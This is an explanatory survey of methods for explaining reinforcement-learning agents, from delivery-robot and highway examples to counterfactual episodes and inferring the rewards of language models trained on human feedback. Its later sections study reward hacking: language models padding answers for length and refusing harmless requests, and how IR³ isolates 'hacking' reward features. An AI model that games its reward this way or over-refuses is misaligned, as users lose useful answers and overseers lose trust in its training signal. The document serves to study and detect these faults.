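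The collision measure includes only action probabilities. It therefore tracks crashes as long as the other two quantities stay the same, but changing the policy usually changes how often the agent reaches each situation.

This can go badly wrong when the delivery robot faces a second fork, where the ice is riskier. An engineer might measure the probability of taking the ice either at the first fork or averaged over both.

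| Policy | Measure at first fork | Average over both forks | Slips per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice at either fork | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Dry at first fork, ice at second | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Dry at both forks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both measures fall when the robot switches from the first policy to the second, yet slips double. Adding the second fork does not correct the order, because the robot never reaches that fork under the first policy. The first policy would take the ice there, which raises the measure but causes no slips.

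The six highway situations have the same weakness. In all of them, the car is in one of the two outer lanes, so the measure omits crashes from the middle lanes. An agent that never leaves the right-hand lane would never encounter the two situations on the left. Rachum and colleagues warn that a policy can have arbitrary probabilities in situations it never visits, so this agent could score highly on part of m_c without ever having the crashes that part describes.

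They also picked the six situations by hand from a single training run, so the measure was likely to be high for that agent at those moments. The paper does not test whether the measure predicts the crash rates of other agents. Crashes can also take many forms. They make this point about overtaking, where one driver may change lanes 20 metres behind a vehicle and another 10 metres behind, so a measure based on the first distance could miss the second driver.

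*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives an example that distinguishes effects on actions from effects on outcomes even more clearly. A car follows the arrow on a road sign if the arrow is visible and otherwise turns at random. At the first junction, the arrow raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1, but both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes, so the return is 8 with or without the arrow. At the second junction, the arrow affects behaviour just as strongly, but a wrong turn takes the car off the map, so the arrow also raises the expected return from 4 to 9.

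Beechey and colleagues therefore calculate separate Shapley values for behaviour and outcomes. They use the expected return as the outcome but say the framework can be extended to other outcomes. For the highway agent, an engineer could divide the expected number of crashes, instead of m_c, among the features.

The formal definition of BXRL would allow this too, because it accepts any function from a policy to a number, and each policy has a definite crash rate in a given environment. Only the commentary on the definition restricts measures to action probabilities.

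As a compromise, an engineer who wants to avoid repeated simulation could use a measure that covers the situations the agent meets, weighted by how often it meets them. The measure would multiply the probability of each action by the number of crashes expected to follow. The return target in Hu and colleagues' method has a similar form but uses the agent's own reward. If that reward were replaced with −1 per crash, the method's scores would indicate which experiences made the car crash more or less.

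This compromise works for small policy changes. Large changes require simulating the whole foil, because the compromise then has the same problem as comparing Q-values at the second fork.

Kim and colleagues do this for behaviours that users describe in words, such as smoother control. Their system changes each action gradually from the previous one towards the one the agent would have chosen. It then simulates the result and compares the future states and rewards.

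### Changing a few actions in one past episode

Users often ask about a past event, such as yesterday's slip. The average over all trips does not explain that event, because chance affected that particular trip. Saulières found only six works that compare an agent's run with a version in which some actions differ.

*Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) presents a method for finding the best alternative to a recorded episode that changes at most k of its actions. The method keeps the effects of chance the same as in the original episode as far as possible. Its causal model gives every possible next state a score, equal to the logarithm of the state's probability plus a random number, and the state with the highest score occurs. What actually happened narrows down what the random numbers could have been. The method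 reuses numbers consistent with what happened to calculate what would have followed from another action.

If the delivery robot slipped on the ice, it would slip again on a repeat of the trip with the same luck. The trip returned 20 − 4 − 10 = 6, and the dry route would have returned 12. In hindsight, the foil would have returned 6 more than the agent's choice, although over many trips it returned 3 less on average. If the foil returned more on average, that would mean training fell short, but on a single trip it may only mean bad luck, and a user who sees one bad trip could mistake a reasonable decision for a fault.

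The algorithm finds the best changes by working backwards from the end of the episode. For each state and each number of remaining changes, it compares keeping the recorded action with switching to the best alternative, which uses up one change. This avoids trying every combination, so the computing time grows in proportion to the length of the episode and to k.

Tsirtsis and colleagues applied this to 73 patients who had received up to 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The actions were 11 session themes, and the reward was higher when symptoms were milder. Changing up to three sessions would have improved the expected outcome only slightly for most patients, but by more than 3% for 20% of patients.

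For one patient, it was 9.5% better. The method recommended replacing some sessions on questioning negative thoughts with sessions on becoming more active, especially when the patient started to get worse. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial found this sensible. However, the researchers estimated the effect of every theme from the same small group of patients, and they did not show the explanations to the therapists.

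The therapists had no numerical reward to maximise. The method needs only their actions, a model of what each action leads to and a reward for judging the result. An engineer can therefore use the user's reward R' from the start, even if nobody knows which reward the agent was trained on.

The causal model is harder to justify. Suppose the robot slipped on the icy route, where the chance of slipping is 0.1, and the user asks about the partly icy route, which takes 5 steps and has a 0.05 chance of a slip. If the same freezing rain causes slips on both routes, the probability that the robot would also have slipped on the partly icy route is up to 0.5. If the causes are unrelated, the probability is 0.05, and if they never occur together, it is 0. The expected return in hindsight could therefore be anywhere from 10 to 15. We can't tell from recorded trips which value is right, because no trip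 takes both routes.

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, use the whole range to find the fewest action changes that guarantee an expected return above a threshold, whichever causal model is true. They also allow for errors in the estimated probabilities. In the robot's case, only the dry route guarantees a return of 12. Someone who assumed the causes were unrelated would also accept the partly icy route, with an expected return of 14.5.

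In one example, the agent moves on a four-by-four grid with a fire in the middle and a goal in the far corner. In the recorded episode, it walked into the fire. With one change, the agent moves back towards the start on its second step, then avoids the fire in most simulated continuations but never reaches the goal. With two changes, it replaces the step that led into the fire and reaches the goal in over 60% of cases.

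The number of changes therefore depends on which outcome the user asks about. The explanation needs one changed action if the user asks only about the fire, and two if the user asks about reaching the goal.

In these experiments, the single causal model used by Tsirtsis and colleagues often produced too few suggested changes. Lally and colleagues also compared how well the recommended actions would do in the worst case. On a frozen lake with holes, the average return was about 35 with their method and −5 with the single causal model.

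The guarantee covers only causal models that satisfy two assumptions about how an observed result should affect the alternatives. Without these assumptions, the possible probabilities often range from 0 to 1, and the calculation gives almost no information. The method also needs a lot of data. Most experiments used 100,000 simulated episodes, far more than the 73 courses of therapy. With less data, the ranges widen and the method may recommend more changes than necessary.

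In both methods, once the changes are used up, the remaining actions have to match the recorded ones step by step, even though the agent is now in a different position. This helps explain why the agent with one change avoided the fire but never found the goal. A trained agent would respond to its new position, so to learn what it would have done after a different first step, the user needs a simulation in which the agent's own policy chooses every later action.

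## A language model whose reward has to be inferred

Most of the explanations so far have relied on a reward that an engineer could read or change, which is rarely possible with a chatbot. Its reward usually comes from a second neural network that learned it from people's choices, and outsiders seldom have access to it. Someone with access can see that one answer scores 2.3 and another 0.7, but not which qualities of the answers caused the difference. If a user asks why a chatbot padded its answer, somebody has to infer what the chatbot's reward favours before comparing that reward with the user's.

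### Learning a reward from people's choices

A language model first learns to predict text and to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A network called a reward model learns to score answers so that the preferred one usually scores higher. The standard formula, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) use in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, is the Bradley–Terry model:

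P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If A scores 1 point more than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 points to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change the predictions.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to give answers with high scores. To stop it from changing too much, training maximises:

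average score − β × D(π ‖ π_0)

Here π_0 is the baseline, the model before this stage, D is the KL divergence, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the baseline. The prompt is the state, and the whole answer counts as a single action.

The reward model's scores only approximate what people want, which makes reward hacking possible. If people often preferred the longer of two answers, the reward model may give points for length itself, and the language model then learns to pad its answers. In this case, R' is the reward the designers intended, and R is the reward the language model exploits.

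### From changed probabilities to a reward

In February 2026, Beigi, Jin and colleagues proposed inferring the reward from how training changed a model's answers. Their method, *IR³*, is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which is used to find a reward that would explain observed behaviour. It requires only samples of answers from the trained model (π_E) and from the baseline.

If training found the best policy for the objective above, the probability of answer y to prompt x is:

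π_E(y | x) = π_0(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

R(x, y) = β ln(π_E(y | x) / π_0(y | x)) + β ln Z(x)

The version printed in *IR³* leaves out β in both places, although the equation before it includes β. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which uses the same relationship to train language models, keeps β. The printed formula is correct for R/β, the reward measured in units of β. This affects what a user can learn, because someone who has only samples of the answers doesn't know β.

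Suppose a prompt has three possible answers:

| Answer | Probability before training | Probability after training | Inferred reward compared with the short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.61β |
| Short | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.41β |

The long answer became 2.5 times as likely and the short one half as likely. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels, and their rewards differ by β ln(2.5 / 0.5) = β ln 5, or about 1.61β. The agent loses this much reward when it gives the short answer instead of the long one.

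Real prompts have far too many possible answers for anyone to calculate Z(x). Beigi and colleagues avoid this by training a network on a guessing task. For each prompt, the network receives one answer from the trained model and four from the baseline. It gives every answer a score, R_θ, and the loss is low when the trained model's answer, y⁺, scores much higher than the baseline's answers, y_j:

loss = −ln [exp(R_θ(x, y⁺)) / (exp(R_θ(x, y⁺)) + Σ_j exp(R_θ(x, y_j)))]

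When one answer is long and the other is short, the chance that the long one came from the trained model and the short one from the baseline is proportional to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The chance of the reverse is proportional to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The long answer therefore came from the trained model with probability 5/6, and the network produces this probability if its scores differ by ln 5 ≈ 1.61. This difference is the same whatever β was, which confirms that the network learns R/β.

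### Clean and hacking parts

The inferred reward is still a neural network, so the researchers split it into parts. The network's last layer multiplies a list of internal numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results. A sparse autoencoder, another network, learns to rebuild that list from a large set of features, only a few of which can be active for any one answer. Because the last layer is a weighted sum, each active feature adds a definite amount to the score:

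R_θ(x, y) ≈ Σ_i ω_i f_i(x, y) + c

Here f_i is the activation of feature i, ω_i is its fixed weight and c is a constant. The result resembles the reward bars of the strategy game agent, except that nobody chose the parts in advance. To name a feature, the researchers collect the 100 passages that activate it most and ask the language model GPT-4o what they have in common.

The method then requires roughly 100 to 500 known examples of reward hacking, such as padded answers with high scores. A feature counts as a hacking feature if it raises the score on these examples and its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above its usual level. The sum of these features is the hacking part of the reward, and the rest is the clean part.

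The clean part can serve as R', an estimate of what the designers intended. Suppose padding features raise the long answer's score by 2.30β relative to the short one, and everything else lowers it by 0.69β. Choosing the short answer would still reduce the agent's own reward by 1.61β, but choosing the long one reduces R' by 0.69β. The user can now learn that the long answer won because of its padding, despite being worse in other ways.

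The formula for π_E also gives an objective counterfactual. If engineers removed the hacking part and retrained the baseline with the same β, the probabilities would be 0.09 for the long answer, 0.36 for the short one and 0.55 for the refusal. A user who wanted the short answer would most often get a refusal, just as the delivery robot with a third route could switch to a route the user had not asked for.

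The 0.41β in favour of refusing counts as "clean" because the known examples were all padded answers. It might still come from a different fault, such as a reward model that scores caution too highly. Conversely, if padded answers also tend to contain useful detail, the features for detail may end up in the hacking part.

### What the tests found

To check the inferred reward, the researchers trained language models on five existing reward models and tried to recover each one. The paper's introduction reports a correlation of at least 0.89 in every case, but the rank correlations in the results table range from 0.81 to 0.89. The inferred and true rewards agreed on which of two answers was better 84% to 88% of the time. An explanation of why one answer was better than another would therefore start from the wrong ranking in about one case in seven.

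The researchers also trained a new copy of the baseline on each inferred reward. GPT-4 preferred these copies' answers to those of the original trained models 45.8% to 49.2% of the time, where 50% would mean they were equally good. This is evidence that the inferred reward leads to similar behaviour, but weaker evidence that it captures the right reasons for it. In a separate comparison, a copy trained by direct preference optimisation, which learns no separate reward network, reached 49.6%, against 48.1% for a copy trained on the inferred reward.

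The tests of reward hacking covered three situations: a synthetic one, where the language model trained on an imperfect stand-in for a known true reward; answers that were too long; and refusals of harmless requests. The table shows how well three scores separated hacked answers from normal ones, measured by AUROC, the chance that a random hacked answer gets a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing would give 0.5.

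| Situation | Score from the reward model | Simple rule, such as length | Hacking part of the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Long answers | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive refusals | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The hacking part did best each time, but the researchers had selected its features using known examples of the same kind of hacking, while the other two scores used no such examples. A classifier trained on those examples would have been a fairer comparison.

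The features themselves are more useful to someone who wants an explanation. For long answers, the method found 22 hacking features: 8 for wordy elaboration, 6 for repetition, 5 for unnecessary caveats and 3 for padding with lists. For excessive refusals, it found 19, including stock refusal phrases, hedging and appeals to safety. The researchers also used the split to retrain the models in four ways, the most effective of which cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. They did not test whether seeing the features helped people understand the models better.

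### Many rewards for the same answers

As with the delivery robot, many rewards can fit a language model's behaviour. Beigi and colleagues accept this, but say they don't need the exact training reward, only one that faithfully explains the change in behaviour and gives stable results for individual features. They also prove that their loss determines the reward except for a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt.

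This is a good reply to a contrastive question about one prompt. The constant cancels if a user asks why the model gave the long answer rather than the short one, but not if the user asks why it refused one request and answered a similar one, because those are different prompts. Reward differences also have no fixed unit because β is missing, so nobody can compare their sizes between models trained with different values of β.

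The proof assumes that the network gets every comparison right, which would take unlimited data. A foil is often an answer that both models rarely give, so the samples contain little information about its score. The formula also assumes that training found the best policy, so if training fell short, the method will treat the model's mistakes as preferences.

The method also explains only what changed during this stage of training. If the baseline already refused 40% of requests and the trained model still does, the inferred reward may have nothing to do with those refusals. The correct answer to "why did it refuse?" would then be that the model learned to refuse earlier.

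In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) deal with the uncertainty by inferring a distribution of rewards. They describe each answer by a list of features and start with a wide range of possible weights on those features. They then compare answers from the trained model with answers from the baseline, and use each comparison to update how plausible each set of weights is. An engineer could then report how many of the plausible rewards favour the long answer, instead of giving a single figure for the agent's trade-off.

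They tested this on language models trained to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward and adding the data in five rounds. After one round, they trained a new model on the average inferred reward. It avoided toxic words by drifting off topic, repeating itself and breaking off mid-sentence. An inferred reward can therefore work reasonably well on the answers it was inferred from but fail on new answers from a different policy. From the second round onwards, the new models reduced toxicity about as much as a model trained on the true reward.

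The distribution also became wider for unfamiliar text, and its spread correlated at 0.989 with the distance from the training data. This is unsurprising in a model that adds up weighted features, because uncertainty about the weights has a larger effect when feature values are unusual. The spread is still useful as a warning that a user's foil is unlike anything in the data.

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, try to narrow down the possible rewards by focusing on pairs of answers that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They require the preferred answer in each of these pairs to score higher by a minimum margin, and prove that this leaves a smaller set of possible rewards. But if the reward's weights can be any size, multiplying them all by a large number achieves the margin without changing which answer scores higher, so some of the excluded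 rewards are scaled-down versions of rewards that remain. In their experiments, models trained on the resulting rewards became less toxic than models trained on rewards from standard methods.

All three methods give one score to a whole answer, so a user who asks about a single sentence would have to compare two complete answers, one with the sentence and one without it. For a conversation or a task with many steps, the methods don't show which later events make an early answer worthwhile.

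### Comparing runs under a learned reward

Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert compare sequences of actions in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*. They assume someone has the learned reward network but can't tell what it rewards. Their explanation shows part of a run next to an alternative that starts from the same state, with the average reward for each. In their example, a car earns an average reward of 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the other lane. A user can guess from this that the reward discourages swerving, and consider whether they agree that it should.

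The researchers choose alternatives by six criteria. The rewards should differ clearly, the two runs should be similar, and each new pair should add something to the earlier ones. The runs should also be realistic, be short, and start from a state where the choice matters. To select such states, the paper maximises −Σ π(a) ln π(a), which it calls negative entropy. That expression is ordinary entropy, which is highest when the policy gives every action the same probability, so the printed formula would select the states where the choice matters least to the agent.

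They tested the method in a grid world with a burning building. The true reward was 10 for each person rescued and 1 for each step spent using a fire extinguisher. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm learned a reward from 1,000 expert runs, and the researchers generated explanations of that reward. They used a neural network in place of people, training it on 800 pairs of runs and testing whether it could predict the rewards of new ones. The network received 46 features of each run, such as the number of people saved and the distance to the extinguisher.

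The predictions correlated with the learned reward at no more than 0.60, although this was much better than with randomly generated alternatives. Pairs with large differences in reward helped most. The researchers suggest that the correlation was limited partly because the learned reward often gave different scores to situations that looked alike. They tested only one reward in one environment, and a neural network, unlike a person, can use dozens of features at once.

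The best search method produced runs that averaged fewer than three steps. Runs this short can easily end before the outcome the user cares about, such as a rescue. An engineer could let both runs continue until the outcome is clear, then score them with both the learned reward and the user's R'. For that pair of runs, the differences in score would show how much learned reward the agent would give up by switching and how much R' the user loses from the agent's choice.

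### Inferring a doctor's priorities

Explanations are easier to read if the inferred reward consists of named outcomes from the start. Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, infer such a reward from medical records. Their example is a doctor who decides at each visit whether to treat a tumour. The reward for an action depends on what the doctor could expect to happen next:

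R = w_u × (expected tumour volume) + w_z × (expected side effects)

Both weights are negative because the doctor wants to reduce both tumour volume and side effects. Suppose treatment would lower tumour volume by 0.2 and raise side effects by 0.3, on scales from 0 to 1. With weights of −0.7 for tumour volume and −0.3 for side effects, treatment changes the immediate reward by 0.14 − 0.09 = 0.05, which favours treating. With the weights swapped, the change is 0.06 − 0.21 = −0.15, which favours waiting. A patient who minds side effects more than the doctor does could see from the weights exactly where they disagree.

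The method first learns to predict how each treatment would affect a patient with a given history. This is difficult because sicker patients get more treatment, which can make a helpful treatment look harmful. The method then searches for reward weights whose best policy leads to the same expected outcomes as the doctor's decisions. It also computes successor features for each candidate policy, so an engineer could re-score the policy with a patient's own weights, or find the best policy for those weights, without experimenting on patients.

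In a simulation with known weights of −0.3 and −0.7, the method estimated the weights more accurately over ten runs than the alternatives did. Its policy matched 81.8% of the simulated doctor's decisions. A version that ignored patients' histories failed to recover the trade-off.

The researchers also applied the method to 6,631 intensive care patients who had received antibiotics. Body temperature had the largest weight, followed by white blood cell count, and the policy matched 83.4% of the doctors' decisions. Nobody knows the doctors' true weights, but the result agrees with medical guidelines, since fever and a high white cell count can be signs of a dangerous infection.

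That agreement also shows a limit of inferred priorities. Doctors give antibiotics to cure the infection, not to lower the temperature, which a fever medicine could do. If the list of outcomes doesn't include the infection, its symptoms are given the weight instead, and a user might conclude that the doctors care mainly about fever.

Bica and colleagues claim only that this reward describes how doctors act, not that doctors calculate anything like it. The description assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and its result, that the weights stay the same over time, and that outcomes simply add up.

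### Tracing a score back to people's choices

A user might also ask where a learned reward came from. Liu, Xu and colleagues explain a bad answer by finding the human comparisons that led the reward model to score it highly. They represent each answer as a list of features, φ, and each comparison as the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one. They then look for a weighted average of comparisons that matches the bad answer:

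φ(bad answer) = Σ_i w_i × [φ(preferred_i) − φ(rejected_i)]

The weights are positive and add up to 1. If the score is a weighted sum of features, the bad answer's score is the average, using these weights, of the score gaps between preferred and rejected answers. For example, if two comparisons have gaps of 2 and 1 and weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the answer scores 1.6. The algorithm adds comparisons one at a time, starting with the most similar, until an average of them matches the answer. If no average matches exactly, the algorithm explains the closest point that an average can reach.

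This could show a user that the chatbot pads its answers because people preferred the longer answer in certain comparisons. But it requires access to the training data, whereas *IR³* needs only samples of the two models' answers.

To test the explanations, the researchers reversed the effect of the selected comparisons on the reward model and then trained the language model further. They did this with three models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, on dialogue and summarisation. For prompts that had received bad answers, GPT-4 and separate reward models rated the new answers better than the old ones 69% to 81% of the time.

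The improvement suggests that the selected comparisons contributed to the bad answers. But the only baseline for these figures is the original model. Reversing other comparisons, or training further on the same prompts, might also have helped.

The method also explains why an answer scored highly, but not why it scored higher than the answer the user expected (the foil). A high score means little by itself, because adding the same number of points to every answer to a prompt leaves people's predicted choices unchanged. An engineer could instead match the difference in features between the actual answer and the foil. Both sides of the equation would then be differences between two answers, and the selected comparisons would show which human choices favoured the long answer over the short one.
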